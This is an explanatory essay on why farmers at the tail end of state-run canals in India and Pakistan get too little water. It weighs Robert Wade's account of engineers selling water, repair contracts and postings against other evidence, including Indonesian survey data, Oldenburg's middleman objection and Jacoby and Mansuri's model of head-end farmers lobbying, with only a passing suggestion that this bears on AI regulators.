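# Corruption and tail-end water shortage in state-run canals, and what they suggest about AI regulators

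## How a state canal works and why the tail runs short

On many large government canals, farmers near the far end get too little water while farmers near the source take more than their share. Researchers call the land nearest the canal's intake the head end and the land furthest from it the tail end. They use the term tail-end deprivation for cases where the tail end regularly gets less water than the rules entitle it to, or gets it less reliably.

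Much of the research comes from India, where the state owns the surface water and a department of each state government builds, runs and repairs the canals. *Secure Rights and Non-Credibility* (Mollinga 2016) cites official figures that put the irrigation capacity of India's larger canal schemes at 47.4 million hectares by 2012, of which farmers were using 35.0 million. Tail-end shortage is also a question of public administration, because canal department staff control something valuable and work where their superiors can rarely see them. Public bodies that oversee leading AI firms may share some of those features.

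### From the dam to the field

The Tungabhadra Left Bank Canal in the southern state of Karnataka, which Mollinga has studied since the early 1990s, has the usual layout. Officials release water from a dam on the river into a main canal more than 200 kilometres long. Over 80 branches, called distributaries, draw on the main canal in turn and carry water towards the fields. Each distributary is between a few kilometres and several tens of kilometres long and has outlets along it, which are pipes with steel gates. At the outlets, water leaves the government's channel and comes under the farmers' control. Each outlet serves roughly 50 to 150 acres, on which several tens of farmers have land.

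On paper, department staff control every gate from the dam through the outlet. Beyond the outlet, farmers dig their own field channels and take turns using the water. Each plot gets the full flow for a number of hours proportional to its size. If an outlet serves 42 hectares, each hectare gets four of the week's 168 hours. In some states, the law divides control less clearly. Telangana's *Telangana Irrigation Utilisation and Command Area Development Act, 1984*, which the state took over from Andhra Pradesh, allows an official to regulate the supply below the outlet as well as above it, while a committee elected by the landholders runs the channels below.

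More importantly, Mollinga found that farmers depart from the written rule at night by raising and lowering outlet gates themselves, blocking the canal to push more water into their own pipe, and paying labourers to guard outlets in the weeks when demand peaks.

The physical design makes such interference hard to avoid. *Trust as a Factor in Canal Performance* (Wade, 1985) describes a typical Indian canal as serving 50,000 to 100,000 hectares or more from a single source, with no storage along the way. Water can take a week or longer to travel from head to tail, so a tail-end farmer whose crop is wilting today depends on how much was released last week and what everyone upstream has done with it since. The flow through an outlet also depends on the water level in the canal beside it. Most of these canals have few cross-regulators, the gates across a canal that hold its level steady, so the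 level fluctuates and staff have to keep adjusting the outlets. Each adjustment then changes the level further upstream, where more gates need adjusting. Wade reports that staff rarely keep this up. Farmers who want a steady flow adjust the outlets themselves, each to suit his own land, which makes the whole canal less predictable.

### Who decides what in the department

An irrigation department is a single hierarchy covering a whole state. According to Wade's *How to Make 'Street Level' Bureaucracies Work Better* (1992), Andhra Pradesh's department designed, built and operated all the state's canal systems, with about 40,000 employees for roughly 40 million people.

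A chief engineer in the state capital sits at the top. Under one set of Indian public works rules, reproduced in the legal database Indian Kanoon, the chief engineer recommends to the government where each engineer should serve, when to transfer him and how to punish him. The government makes the final decision, which gives elected politicians a say over every engineer's career. Below the chief engineer, a superintending engineer runs a "circle" of several divisions and checks that each has the staff it needs and no more.

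Four executive engineers share the Tungabhadra main canal. Each heads a division responsible for one stretch, and the water that one division lets past its lower boundary is all that the next one gets. The department's official table sets how much water should pass each boundary, based on the crops that farmers are supposed to grow. Farmers do not grow those crops, so the engineers have quietly drawn up a second, more realistic table, which they use to settle disputes between divisions.

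In some states an assistant engineer runs the subdivision below the executive engineer, while Telangana has deputy executive engineers between those two ranks. Engineers at this level make most of the decisions farmers notice. Under the Telangana Act, an engineer of at least deputy executive rank can serve as "irrigation officer" and set when water flows, for how long, in what quantity and to which areas in turn. A landholder who objects has fifteen days to appeal to the head of the district administration. The engineer in charge of a subdivision also selects its patrollers, the lowest field workers. Engineers design and supervise maintenance too.

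In the Andhra Pradesh department that Wade described, supervisors and foremen stood between the engineers and the patrollers. Each foreman oversaw five or six patrollers and each supervisor oversaw four or five foremen, so a supervisor had some 20 to 30 patrollers under him, spread over many kilometres of channel. A patroller opens and shuts the gates, reads the water gauges, does light repairs and keeps the channel clear. He is formally carrying out a schedule set by others, but in practice he chooses which gate to attend to first, how far to raise it and whether to ignore signs that somebody has moved it since the day before. The department's rules kept patrollers at a distance from the farmers they served. A patroller could farm no more than a marginal plot, could not work in the area that included his native village, and had to move to another post every six years.

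Even this limited supervision can shrink. When Mollinga returned to the Tungabhadra canal in 2015, he found considerably fewer department staff posted along it than a decade earlier. Telangana, by contrast, has increased supervision, at least in staff numbers. In 2023 its government created 3,905 posts for lascars, the local name for patrollers, and filled them by absorbing village revenue assistants.

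### Crop zoning

The planners of canals in the dry parts of India wanted to spread the water thinly, so that as many farmers as possible could save a modest crop from drought. They did not intend to give every farmer enough water for a full crop of rice. Southern states ration the water through crop zoning, which officials call localisation. The state decides which plots in the command area (the land the canal is meant to irrigate, or *ayacut* in South India) may grow thirsty crops, and in which season. For the Tungabhadra canal, the government published the whole list of plots in its official gazette.

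The Telangana Act defines two main classes of land. "Wet" land may be heavily irrigated for crops such as paddy (rice in flooded fields), sugarcane and banana. "Irrigated dry" land may be only lightly irrigated, for other crops. A farmer breaks the law by watering irrigated dry land as if it were wet, growing two crops on land zoned for one, irrigating in the wrong season, or irrigating unzoned land. The penalty is an extra water charge, and prosecution may follow.

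Following the zoning is a big sacrifice for a farmer, because crops that need more water generally pay better. Mollinga calculates that two seasons of rice use four to five times as much water as the single dry crop prescribed on much of the Tungabhadra land. If all the land were zoned for that one dry crop, farmers on a fifth to a quarter of it could use up the entire supply by growing rice twice a year. Something close to this happened. The reservoir was ready in 1953, but the canal network was not complete until 1968, and until then the farmers it had already reached had plenty of water. India was short of food, and the government encouraged them to grow as much as they could. By the time the channels reached the tail, rice was well established at the head. Officials still draw up long lists of violations and fines every season, and still calculate water releases as though farmers kept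 to the zoning.

Farmers also irrigate land outside the plan. The Hans India (2019) reported that officials allotted water for 321,000 acres under the Somasila reservoir in Andhra Pradesh and warned that there would be no more. Farmers planted about 50,000 acres beyond that and then ran short of water. In Pakistan, the newspaper Dawn reported that Sindh's irrigation department had threatened to close the outlets of growers who planted rice along canals where the law forbids it.

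### Ten outlets on one canal

When outlets near the head of a canal take more than their share, those at the tail run short. Suppose a canal carries 100 units of water to ten outlets, each entitled to 10. The first five take 15 each, which uses up 75 units. The sixth and seventh get their 10, the eighth gets the remaining 5, and the last two get nothing. If the river runs low and the canal carries only 90 units, while the first five outlets still take 15 each, the sixth gets 10, the seventh gets 5, and the last three get nothing.

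| Outlet | Entitlement | Receives when the canal carries 100 | Receives when the canal carries 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 (each) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 units there is no overall shortage. The head has taken 25 units too many and the tail is 25 short, so an engineer who checked only the volume released from the dam would find nothing wrong. The second case shows why tail-end supply is unreliable as well as small. The whole loss falls on the seventh and eighth outlets, whereas each outlet would have lost only one unit if all ten had shared the cut equally. The farmers at the seventh outlet, who had been getting their full share, cannot count on it from one season to the next.

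Real canals can be this lopsided. In *Complict and Inequality in Surface Irrigation*, Vashishtha and Singh compared three villages along a distributary in Bihar, a poor state in eastern India. Canal water met 90 to 95 per cent of irrigation needs in the head village, 40 to 50 per cent in the middle one and none in the tail village, where farmers pumped groundwater with diesel engines or bought it from neighbours at 70 to 80 rupees an hour. The figures are rough, because they come from group discussions in one village at each point and nobody measured the flows, but faulty memory is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

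In their second case, in the richer state of Punjab, the tail ran short even though the researchers found practically no theft of water in the villages they visited. The department there uses *warabandi*, a system of fixed turns by the clock. Canal water met less than a fifth of the tail village's needs, compared with half in the middle village. (The head village was not a useful comparison, because uneven ground kept canal water off part of its land.) Vashishtha and Singh put most of the blame on the department, which did not have to account for its failure to maintain the channels.

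### What makes access worth paying for

Canal water in India is cheap, and farmers often don't pay for it. Mollinga cites official collection rates for water fees of between 2 and 8 per cent. When cheap water is also scarce, it creates what economists call a rent, the gap between what something is worth to its user and what the user officially pays. In an invented example, if a season's water is worth 500 rupees an acre to a farmer and the official charge is 50, the rent is 450 rupees, and whoever controls the gate can demand any sum up to that amount for opening it. A farmer who pays a bribe of 300 rupees is still 150 rupees better off than with no water.

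The farmer's alternatives limit the bribe. If a neighbour with a well will supply the same acre for 200 rupees, the largest bribe anyone can extract for canal water is 150 rupees. A higher official charge would also shrink the rent, by moving part of it to the treasury. The rent exists even if nobody takes a bribe. A head-end farmer who takes water without bribing anyone keeps all 450 rupees, so he has as much reason as any official to defend the arrangement. Economists use the term rent-seeking for efforts to capture rents through position or influence instead of producing anything.

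Economics also helps to explain why nobody stops it. A canal is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep people out and that whatever one person takes is no longer there for the rest. It runs past hundreds of farms, and a farmer can cut the bank at night with a spade and leave little trace. Each farmer would like everyone else to follow the rules while he ignores them, and what he fears most is being the only one who obeys. In a fishing ground, the usual example of a common-pool resource, everyone who overfishes suffers in the end. A head-end farmer, however, loses nothing when those below him take water against the rules, because he has already had his. The farmers best placed to break the rules therefore have the least to gain from an agreement to keep them.

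The usual remedy is to put an official in charge, and that raises a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who has his own interests and knows more than the principal about what he has done. Irrigation departments have this problem at every level, from the government and its chief engineer down to the foreman and his patrollers. When a tail-end village complains that its channel is dry, the cause may be a leak, a theft, a low release from the dam or a patroller who took money to leave a gate open upstream. The engineer will usually have to ask the patroller which it was. Wade points out that information in an Indian department travels upwards one rank at a time, so each rank partly controls what the next one learns. He also criticises the standard theory for assuming that only subordinates cheat. Superiors can exploit their subordinates too, and he thought the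 field staff of Indian irrigation departments would find the omission laughable.

Researchers have offered four main explanations for water shortages at the tail, and more than one can be true of the same canal. After fieldwork in Andhra Pradesh, Wade blamed corrupt administration, in which engineers sell water and works contracts and pay politicians for the posts that let them do so. Others point to influential irrigators, who trade votes and local standing for more water than the rules allow. Some blame poor design and measurement, because a canal that cannot deliver or record the planned flows will leave its tail short of water even if the staff are honest. Others blame staff who do not answer to irrigators and who keep the same jobs and pay whether or not water reaches the last field.

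## Wade's account of engineers who sold water, works and postings

Robert Wade went to Andhra Pradesh to study how a canal system works, and came to think he could not explain it without explaining bribery. In *The System of Administrative and Political Corruption* (1982) and *The Market for Public Office* (1985), he argued that irrigation engineers collected large sums from contractors and farmers and passed part of the money to the senior officers and politicians who controlled their postings. He considered this corruption an important reason, on the government's side, why canal-irrigated farming did so badly.

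Between 1976 and 1981 Wade made six visits of one to four months each to the same small area, and talked informally with dozens of engineers, other officials and farmers. *Black Incomes from Public Expenditure*, a chapter in a 1980s study of India's untaxed economy by the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), quotes his defence of the method. He thought random samples and questionnaires were useless for studying corruption, and that a researcher had to live in the place and keep asking both farmers and officials. Wade disguised Andhra Pradesh as "a South Indian state", presumably to protect the people who talked to him.

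Wade's figures are more credible because he questioned both engineers and farmers. An engineer has reason to understate what he takes, and a farmer who resents paying has reason to exaggerate, so a figure they agree on deserves more trust than one from either alone. The figures are still estimates from one small area, and Wade made them without seeing anyone's private accounts.

### Money from contractors

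An executive engineer received a grant each year to maintain the canals in his division, and he hired private contractors to do the work. According to Wade, the department's staff by long custom took 8.5 per cent of every contract. The executive engineer, who usually decided which tender to accept, took 2.5 per cent. The clerks took 1 per cent, and the assistant engineer and the supervisor split the remaining 5 per cent.

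Those percentages assume that the contractor did everything the contract specified, which Wade found almost never happened. Contractors skimped on materials, and the engineers who should have stopped them took a share of the saving. With this money included, officials normally received at least 25 per cent of the value of the intended work, and sometimes as much as 50 per cent. On a contract for 100,000 rupees, the customary cut is 8,500. If officials receive 25 per cent in total, they collect another 16,500 by letting the contractor skimp, and the canal gets at most 75,000 rupees' worth of repairs.

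The skimping probably harms the tail more than the customary cut does. A contractor can add the 8.5 per cent he expects to hand over to his price; the treasury then pays for it, and the repair may still be sound. But if he clears only half the silt, the channel carries less water, and the last outlets usually go short.

The state's Accountant General checked the department's books, but no independent body measured what contractors had built, so auditors were poorly placed to notice bad work. Wade observed that the audit steered engineers towards charging the correct price for bad structures, because an inflated price for a good structure could show up in the accounts.

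### Money from farmers

Engineers also sold water. Wade estimated that in the late 1970s an assistant engineer made about 80,000 rupees a year in illicit income, perhaps 30,000 from works and 50,000 from farmers. His official pay, with allowances, averaged about 23,000. An executive engineer made at least 260,000 rupees in illicit income, about nine times his official pay of 28,500.

As NIPFP points out, the two kinds of income come from different people. Money from works comes out of the public budget, while a bribe for water is paid by the farmer and gives the official a share of the rent in cheap, scarce water. The bribe is the only payment villagers can see, although the missing repairs may cost the farmer more in the end.

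Wade's most original point was that officials can sell water without a real shortage, because uncertainty about supply is enough. Staff could make money by cutting off an area's supply, by threatening to cut it off, or by spreading word that water would be short. These methods worked on vulnerable land near the head of a canal as well as at the tail.

For the invented farmer in the earlier example, water for one acre is worth 450 rupees more than the official charge. If he is certain that it will come, he has no reason to pay anybody extra. If he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it will fail, he gains by paying anything up to 45 rupees to make it certain. If a patroller then spreads word that the reservoir is low, the farmer may come to believe that the chance of failure is six in ten. The same promise of water is then worth up to 270 rupees to him, even though nobody has touched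 a gate and the canal is carrying as much water as before.

This gave engineers a reason to keep farmers poorly informed. Wade found the department lax, and at times negligent, in telling farmers about changes in the water supply. Farmers had stopped trusting its announcements, including the canal's opening and closing dates. When the executive engineer warned that water would be short in the second season, farmers were liable to take it as a signal to come forward with bribes. A truthful warning therefore lost much of its use, because farmers who might have planted a less thirsty crop in a dry year could not tell whether the shortage was real or the engineer wanted money.

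Poor communication does not prove that anyone intended to profit from it, because a department that cannot predict its own flows will also get its announcements wrong. Wade's account adds a reason why engineers would leave the problem alone even if they knew how to fix it.

Villagers in Pakistan have accused officials more directly. They told Dawn that irrigation officials had put bricks under the sluice-gate regulators to reduce the flow, then demanded bribes to let the proper amount through. A greenhouse owner said that irrigating an acre had taken an hour and a half the year before, and that he could now water less than half an acre in that time. His complaint is evidence that the flow had fallen, but it does not establish why, and the accusation about the bricks remains the farmers' word against the department's.

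### The market in postings

Engineers paid to get posts in operation and maintenance, where they could earn several times their salary. Their colleagues in design or inspection had far fewer opportunities to make extra money. Wade put the price of an executive engineer's post at 50,000 to 400,000 rupees, depending on how much illicit income the division could yield. The minister controlled these transfers and received the money. An assistant engineer's post cost 25,000 to 50,000 rupees, which senior officers in the department shared with one or two members of the state legislature.

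The rules on transfers made the market possible. Suhardiman and Mollinga (2016), in *Institutionalised corruption in Indonesian irrigation*, summarise the findings of Wade's 1985 paper on these rules. Officials were supposed to change posts within three years. They had no right to be consulted about where they went, or even to state a preference. Nobody had to give a reason for a transfer, and there was no appeal procedure. An engineer therefore had few legitimate ways to get the post he wanted or keep the one he had.

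An engineer could not easily leave either. Wade described a closed career system, in which most officials stay until they retire and only those who have reached certain ranks can compete for the top jobs. An engineer who refused to take part could expect to spend his career in the posts nobody else wanted. A man with ordinary ambitions, or with children at a school in town, therefore had reason to pay for a posting and then had to recover the money, so Wade's account does not depend on engineers being unusually greedy.

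How fast an engineer had to recover the price of his post depended on how long he held it. An engineer who bought a post for 100,000 rupees and held it for two years, for example, would have to collect 50,000 a year on top of his salary to break even. If the minister moved him after one year, he would have to collect the full 100,000 in that year. Since he could not know in advance how long he would stay, it was safest to collect as much as possible early on. A repair that would save water five years later would not benefit him, because somebody else would hold the post by then.

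Shorter postings do not automatically make the minister richer. Suppose a division yields 150,000 rupees a year and engineers will bid for it as long as they can keep 100,000 a year. They will pay 100,000 for a two-year term but only 50,000 for a one-year term, so the minister gets 50,000 a year either way. He does better only if he can sell a two-year term and then remove the buyer early, or make the buyer pay again to stay. Both depend on transfers being unpredictable, which they are because engineers are given no reasons for them and cannot appeal.

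Wade's figures suggest that buying a post was usually a good investment. An assistant engineer making 80,000 rupees a year on the side would recover 25,000 to 50,000 in about four to eight months. For an executive engineer making 260,000 a year, a post costing 50,000 would pay for itself in ten weeks, and one costing 400,000 in about a year and a half. The last estimate is probably too long, since the expensive divisions yielded more than average. The most expensive post cost fourteen times an executive engineer's annual salary.

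### Legislators and ministers

Politicians needed the money because elections were expensive. People in the area Wade studied said that a man needed at least 100,000 rupees to consider standing for the state legislature, except perhaps in seats reserved for the Scheduled Castes, the groups at the bottom of the caste order. That was about three and a half years of an executive engineer's official pay. In the 1981 local elections, even a serious candidate for village head had to expect to spend 30,000 to 50,000 rupees in an average-sized village if anyone stood against him. Candidates commonly bought votes, especially from poorer and lower-caste villagers.

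The costs continued after the election. A legislator had to spend money to keep his supporters between elections, and a minister might have to pay the chief minister for the portfolio he wanted. State parties also had to contribute to national campaigns. Like the engineer, the politician paid to obtain his office and had to raise money to keep it.

In Wade's account, money passed from farmers and the public works budget through the engineers to legislators and ministers, and some of it returned to the villages as payments for votes. The system depended on power over engineers' transfers. A minister could sell a post for cash, and he could also remove an engineer who was slow to pay or who refused favours to the contractors and local leaders on whom the minister relied. The irrigation department was especially valuable to politicians because it spent heavily and its decisions could enrich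 or ruin a locality. Wade believed that similar arrangements existed in other departments, including some with a clean reputation such as agriculture, though he did not set out the evidence.

The same dependence weakened the bodies that were supposed to punish corruption. The irrigation department had a vigilance cell and the state had an anti-corruption bureau, but the minister or the department's top civil servant could block a case. A minister who had sold an engineer his post had reason not to want investigators asking how the engineer had paid for it. Wade thought politicians were more likely to have somebody investigated as part of a struggle among themselves, for instance when a new party took office and wanted to discredit its predecessor.

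The account's strength is that one arrangement explains several facts that would otherwise need separate explanations. Engineers preferred running canals to designing them because the illicit income came from running them. They did not need to run them well, since neither their income nor their promotion depended on how well the canals worked. They also had reason to resist anyone who might reduce their control. When another southern state, at the World Bank's prompting, created a separate department to improve the performance of existing canals, the irrigation department fought it fiercely. It objected even to the new department's work below the outlet, and still more to its attempts to influence the main canal.

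### When a bribe brings water to the tail

Wade conceded that corruption sometimes helped tail-end farmers, whom it usually harmed. They could pool their money and pay staff to patrol the upstream sluices more closely than usual. He thought that some tail-end villages and distributaries would almost certainly have received no water in a shortage without these payments.

Such a bribe can make the whole canal more productive. If a head-end field has plenty of water, another day's flow adds little to its crop, but the same flow might save a wilting crop at the tail. Wade found what seemed to be cases in which upstream villages sent more water down without a matching loss of yield. In those cases the bribe improved both efficiency and fairness.

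Wade had a strong impression that officials did not rescue tail-end crops in this way on a large scale. Bringing water to the tail is hard work, because patrollers have to watch every gate upstream, day and night, for as long as the shortage lasts. Officials could make money from works contracts with little effort, and could make more by threatening to cut off a village or starting a rumour. These easier methods raised uncertainty along the whole canal, and Wade judged that the harm they did outweighed the benefit of occasionally rescuing a tail-end crop. He based this judgement on fieldwork, and gave no count of how often each happened or measurement of the water involved.

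The concession also bears on the economist Nathaniel Leff's 1964 suggestion that bribes could encourage investment in poor countries by making the government's behaviour more predictable for business. Wade was sceptical, since on the canals he studied the officials who took bribes profited from making the water supply less predictable. A farmer who had paid might feel safer than his neighbour, but both faced a more uncertain season than if officials had kept honestly to a timetable.

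Wade also did not think that a department could solve the problem just by stamping out bribes and enforcing the crop zoning. In many places the zoning made no ecological sense, so some of the farmers who paid to break it were using their land sensibly. Officials who lost their illicit income would press for higher salaries, and if the government raised the money through taxes, the poor might end up worse off. Wade even wondered whether kickbacks helped to explain why there were so many canals. In some states irrigation took more than half of the development budget, even though a large scheme took five to ten years to produce results. That is a long time for a politician who needs to reward supporters now, but the contracts brought in money immediately.

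### Evidence from other places

Wade's fieldwork covered one small area, so it matters whether others found the same thing elsewhere. The oldest evidence comes from the 1964 report of the Santhanam Committee, which the Indian government set up to study how to prevent corruption. Many witnesses told the committee that contractors for the public works departments, from which the irrigation departments later split off, usually paid officials 7 to 11 per cent. Executive engineers and their subordinates shared the money, and a superintending engineer occasionally got a part. Contractors who did not pay had trouble getting the department to settle their bills. Wade's customary 8.5 per cent falls within the committee's range, although he worked more than a decade later and talked to different people.

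Pant's 1979 study of the Kosi canal in Bihar reported much larger losses. Contractors there normally gave about 30 per cent of the bill to engineers and supervisors and another 10 per cent to office staff. They kept 10 to 20 per cent as profit, which left 40 to 50 per cent for the works. Pant also mentioned, without elaborating, that engineers paid huge sums for postings of their choice and for moves from design or investigation to works. This closely matches Wade's account.

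Talwar estimated in 1984 that officials, politicians and contractors siphoned off as much as 25 to 30 per cent of the recorded cost of public works in and around Delhi. He separated the customary cuts, which many officials share, from larger conspiracies to inflate a project's estimated cost, which usually involve only a few people and need a powerful politician's approval. Wade mostly described customary cuts. His minimum of 25 per cent would not include any money that politicians and contractors had added to the estimate before the engineers divided up the contract.

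Transparency International (2008), the anti-corruption organisation, also gives a figure of 25 per cent for India, estimating that corruption adds at least that much to irrigation contracts. The match with Wade's figure may be a coincidence, or the estimate may go back to his work. The two figures measure different things. Wade's minimum was a quarter of the value of the intended work, while adding 25 per cent to an honest price of 100 rupees produces a bill of 125, of which corruption accounts for a fifth.

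The most detailed comparison comes from Indonesia. Between September 2003 and February 2005, Diana Suhardiman interviewed 100 people about a practice called *upeti*, an old word for the tribute that followers owed to a king. All 61 who worked for the national irrigation agency confirmed that they had taken part. The other 39, including officials in other ministries, politicians and academics, all confirmed that the practice existed.

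Most of the money came from construction projects, which foreign donors often funded. Suhardiman and Mollinga describe how the head of a project typically kept 10 per cent of its budget and passed 20 per cent to senior officials, whether or not they were involved in the project. Provincial officials then took up to 15 per cent of the remainder, and district officials took 10 per cent of what was left. This left the contractors about 54 of every 100 rupiah, including their profit. The shares varied because each project head negotiated them with his superiors and the contractors.

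This evidence is stronger than most because people at different levels of the agency gave matching figures, and officials in the provinces and districts showed Suhardiman the second set of accounts in which they recorded the payments. She did not see the equivalent accounts at the national level.

Promotion depended on these payments, as it did in Wade's account. In November 2003 the minister of public works declared in a speech that staff no longer had to deliver *upeti* to high officials. A mid-career official commented that the minister could forbid the payments but could not stop them as long as people had to pay to advance. The practice had taken shape under President Soeharto and continued after his long rule ended in 1998.

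Indonesia differed from Andhra Pradesh in other respects. The agency put some of the money into a reserve that paid for staff's medical treatment, their children's education and family weddings, and it could refuse to help anyone who broke the informal rules. Many officials felt obliged to take part and did not describe this as a calculation of profit. Suhardiman and Mollinga conclude that higher salaries alone would not end the practice. Because their study follows project money, it supports Wade's claims about works and promotion but has little bearing on those about the sale of water.

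| Place and period | Source | Officials' share of works money |
|---|---|---|
| Public works in India, before 1964 | Santhanam Committee | 7 to 11 per cent by custom |
| Kosi canal, Bihar, 1970s | Pant | About 40 per cent |
| Canal maintenance in Andhra Pradesh, late 1970s | Wade | 8.5 per cent by custom, 25 to 50 per cent with the savings on materials |
| Public works in and around Delhi, early 1980s | Talwar | Up to 25 to 30 per cent, including money taken by politicians and contractors |
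| Irrigation projects in Indonesia, 2003 to 2005 | Suhardiman and Mollinga | About 46 per cent |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, since some include skimped materials or contractors' gains and others do not. Almost all of them rest on what people said in confidence. NIPFP acknowledges that its own off-the-record interviews can be corroborated only by other such interviews, and it declined to estimate a national total. Even so, researchers in such different places would be unlikely to hear of fixed percentages, divided by rank, if no such arrangements existed.

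The evidence on selling water is thinner. Rinaudo (2002), in *Corruption and allocation of water*, used water measurements and information about farmers from 420 outlets in southern Punjab, Pakistan. He concluded that corruption can determine who gets the water in a large public canal system. Because he did not rely on conversations alone, his study is a useful check on the part of Wade's account that is hardest to document.

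That part may also have become less important in the region where Wade worked. Mollinga's fieldwork there suggests that bribes for water have declined over the decades, so works contracts now provide a larger share of illicit income. Possibly this is because the canals have fewer staff and the department has less authority, which leaves farmers with little need to bribe patrollers. The buying and selling of posts does not seem to have changed. If Mollinga is right, corruption today would harm the tail mainly through bad construction and neglected repairs, and head-end farmers may be taking for free the water they used to pay for.

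Allegations about irrigation contracts in Maharashtra, in western India, show how much harder it is to prove a case against particular people. In 2012 official figures appeared to show that irrigation had barely expanded in a decade of heavy spending. A serving chief engineer, Vijay Pandhare, alleged that officials had inflated the cost estimates of projects. The deputy chief minister, who had earlier been irrigation minister, resigned but returned to office within three months. India's national auditor documented long delays and large cost increases on the state's irrigation projects. This supports the view that the state managed the projects badly and got poor value from its contracts, but it does not establish that anyone took a bribe or that engineers passed money to politicians. In 2019 the state's anti-corruption bureau told the Bombay High Court that it had found no criminal liability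 on the former irrigation minister's part.

### Whether the bribes reached the officials

The political scientist Philip Oldenburg raised a problem for interview evidence of this kind in *Middlemen in Third-World Corruption* (1987). He had studied a land consolidation programme in Uttar Pradesh that exchanged farmers' scattered plots for more compact holdings. He argued that a middleman who takes a farmer's money and promises to bribe an official may keep the money. The farmer will then report in good faith a bribe that no official received.

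An invented case shows how this can work even when the official is honest. Ten farmers each give a middleman 100 rupees to win a favourable decision. The official has never heard of the middleman and decides five cases in the farmers' favour on their merits. The middleman returns the money to the five who lost, telling them that the official would not accept it, and keeps 500 rupees. The five who won now believe that they bought the decision, and the other five believe that somebody else paid more. All ten will tell a researcher that the official takes bribes, and the middleman benefits from encouraging that belief.

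Canals give middlemen similar opportunities. A patroller can say that the engineer is demanding money, and a village leader can collect contributions for an official he never meets. Wade talked to engineers as well as farmers, which offers some protection against this problem. The objection also applies less to contractors' kickbacks, because a contractor deals regularly with the officials who accept his tender and approve his bill, and would soon find out if his payments were not reaching them.

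The price of postings also suggests that the farmers' money reached the engineers, who would not pay tens of thousands of rupees for a post in which middlemen kept all the bribes. This evidence is weaker for assistant engineers. On Wade's figures, an assistant engineer made 30,000 rupees a year from works, which would by itself repay the price of his post in ten to twenty months. Assistant engineers could therefore have bought posts even if much of the farmers' money never reached them.

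Oldenburg's objection may be strongest at the top of the system, where money for a transfer could pass through a minister's agents. An agent who sells a posting that the minister was going to grant anyway is like the middleman with his ten farmers. So Wade's claim that ministers received this money is less certain than his claim that engineers paid it. Publishing the rules and the reasons for each decision might put brokers out of business if they keep most of the money, but if ministers depend on it to pay for elections, they have good reason to prevent publication.

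### Wade's remedies

Wade recommended training canal managers in management and agronomy as well as engineering, hoping they would take pride in running a canal well. He knew that training was often recommended and often ineffective. He proposed it partly because civil service rules prevented the more obvious solution of rewarding good canal managers with better pay or faster promotion. If the government made an exception for them while they remained ordinary civil servants, other departments would demand the same.

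His second proposal was to build many more reservoirs along the canals, between the dam and the fields. The department would fill each one on dates announced in advance, and farmers would take more responsibility for sharing out the water below, as they already did with the small village reservoirs known in South India as tanks. This addresses the problem he described better than training does, because it directly reduces uncertainty about the water supply. Farmers who can see a full reservoir are harder to frighten with talk of a shortage. However, land for reservoirs is expensive, and the terrain does not always allow them. Officials could also still take money for filling one reservoir before another, although a missed date on a public schedule would be easier to notice than a gate lowered by a few centimetres.

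In his 1985 paper on trust, Wade wanted to change how the irrigation organisation links construction to the running of finished canals, where its operating budget comes from, and how large an area it covers. He saw East Asia's irrigation associations as a model, and had also studied canal organisation in South Korea. A body that runs a single canal would, among other things, have fewer distant posts with which to reward or threaten its staff.

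None of this would remove the politicians' need for money, and Wade thought irrigation reform would be difficult unless elections became cheaper. But he warned against simply keeping politicians out. Engineers liked to complain of political interference, and he thought economists accepted the complaint too readily. A legislator who sold postings also needed votes, and could press an engineer to send water to a village that had none. Without such legislators, farmers would often have faced worse extortion, because they could have appealed only to the department that was taking their money. Wade wanted one or more mass parties strong enough to insist that officials do their jobs.

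## The view that influential irrigators bend the allocation

In Wade's account, officials initiate the corruption by cutting off the water, or letting farmers fear that they will, and then collecting money. Other researchers argue that certain farmers are the stronger party, and that wealthy, politically connected landowners take more than their share because canal staff dare not refuse them. The engineer may well accept a bribe, but an honest engineer in the same post would face the same pressure, and the landowners could have him transferred if he refused.

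This view, like Wade's account, depends on political control over postings. *Misgoverning the Commons* (Jacoby and Mansuri, 2017) cites fieldwork from southern Punjab in Pakistan, where well-connected farmers used politicians and senior administrators to pressure canal staff. Staff who cooperated won promotions and good postings, and those who did not risked a transfer.

### Two groups lobbying over one official

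Jacoby and Mansuri, who work at the World Bank, built a model of this process and tested it on canals in Pakistan's Punjab province. Outlets there have no gates, so the width of the opening largely determines how much water a group of farmers receives. Farmers usually take more by widening the outlet and paying the local official to leave it alone. Those near the head of a channel also have a reason to lobby against maintenance, because they can gain when the department fails to dredge. Silt raises the water level at the head, which pushes more water through the outlets there, and lowers the level at the tail.

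In the model, the head outlets take all the water they can use and the last outlets get none. Each head outlet pays the local official a bribe. Both groups then lobby his superiors. The head-end farmers want him to stay, while the tail-end farmers want the department to remove him and enforce the official shares. Each group lobbies in proportion to what it stands to gain or lose, and its influence determines how much its lobbying counts. The head's chance of winning is then:

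(head's influence × head's stake) ÷ (head's influence × head's stake + tail's influence × tail's stake)

Suppose a channel has ten outlets and the first five take all the water. Each head outlet gains extra water worth 50,000 rupees. Each tail outlet loses water worth 150,000, because water is worth more when a crop needs it to survive. If the official charges a bribe of 27,000, a head outlet keeps 23,000 of its gain. If head and tail outlets have equal influence, the head's chance of winning is 23 in 173, or about 13 per cent.

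The official earns nothing if he loses his post, so he has to leave the head-end farmers some reason to defend him. If he charged the full 50,000, they would have no reason to. If he charged 10,000, they would try harder to keep him in his post, but he would make little money. On these figures, 27,000 gives him the highest expected income.

If the head has four times the tail's influence, the official can charge more, about 30,000. Each head outlet then has only 20,000 at stake, but the head's chance of winning rises to about 35 per cent. Jacoby and Mansuri show that, in general, a more influential head pays a bigger bribe and still takes more water from the tail. They also make the more unusual prediction that a 1 per cent increase in the head's influence should widen the gap by as much as a 1 per cent decrease in the tail's.

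### Landholdings and water on 448 channels

To test these predictions, Jacoby and Mansuri needed to know who owned land along each channel. A survey in 2016 covered 3,923 outlets on 448 channels, serving about 220,000 farmers. The department's local record-keepers reported how much land each farmer owned, and whether he or his close relatives had ever held a political, official or hereditary position. Brothers in Pakistan often manage inherited land together, so the researchers grouped men with the same father into almost 150,000 families and added up each family's land.

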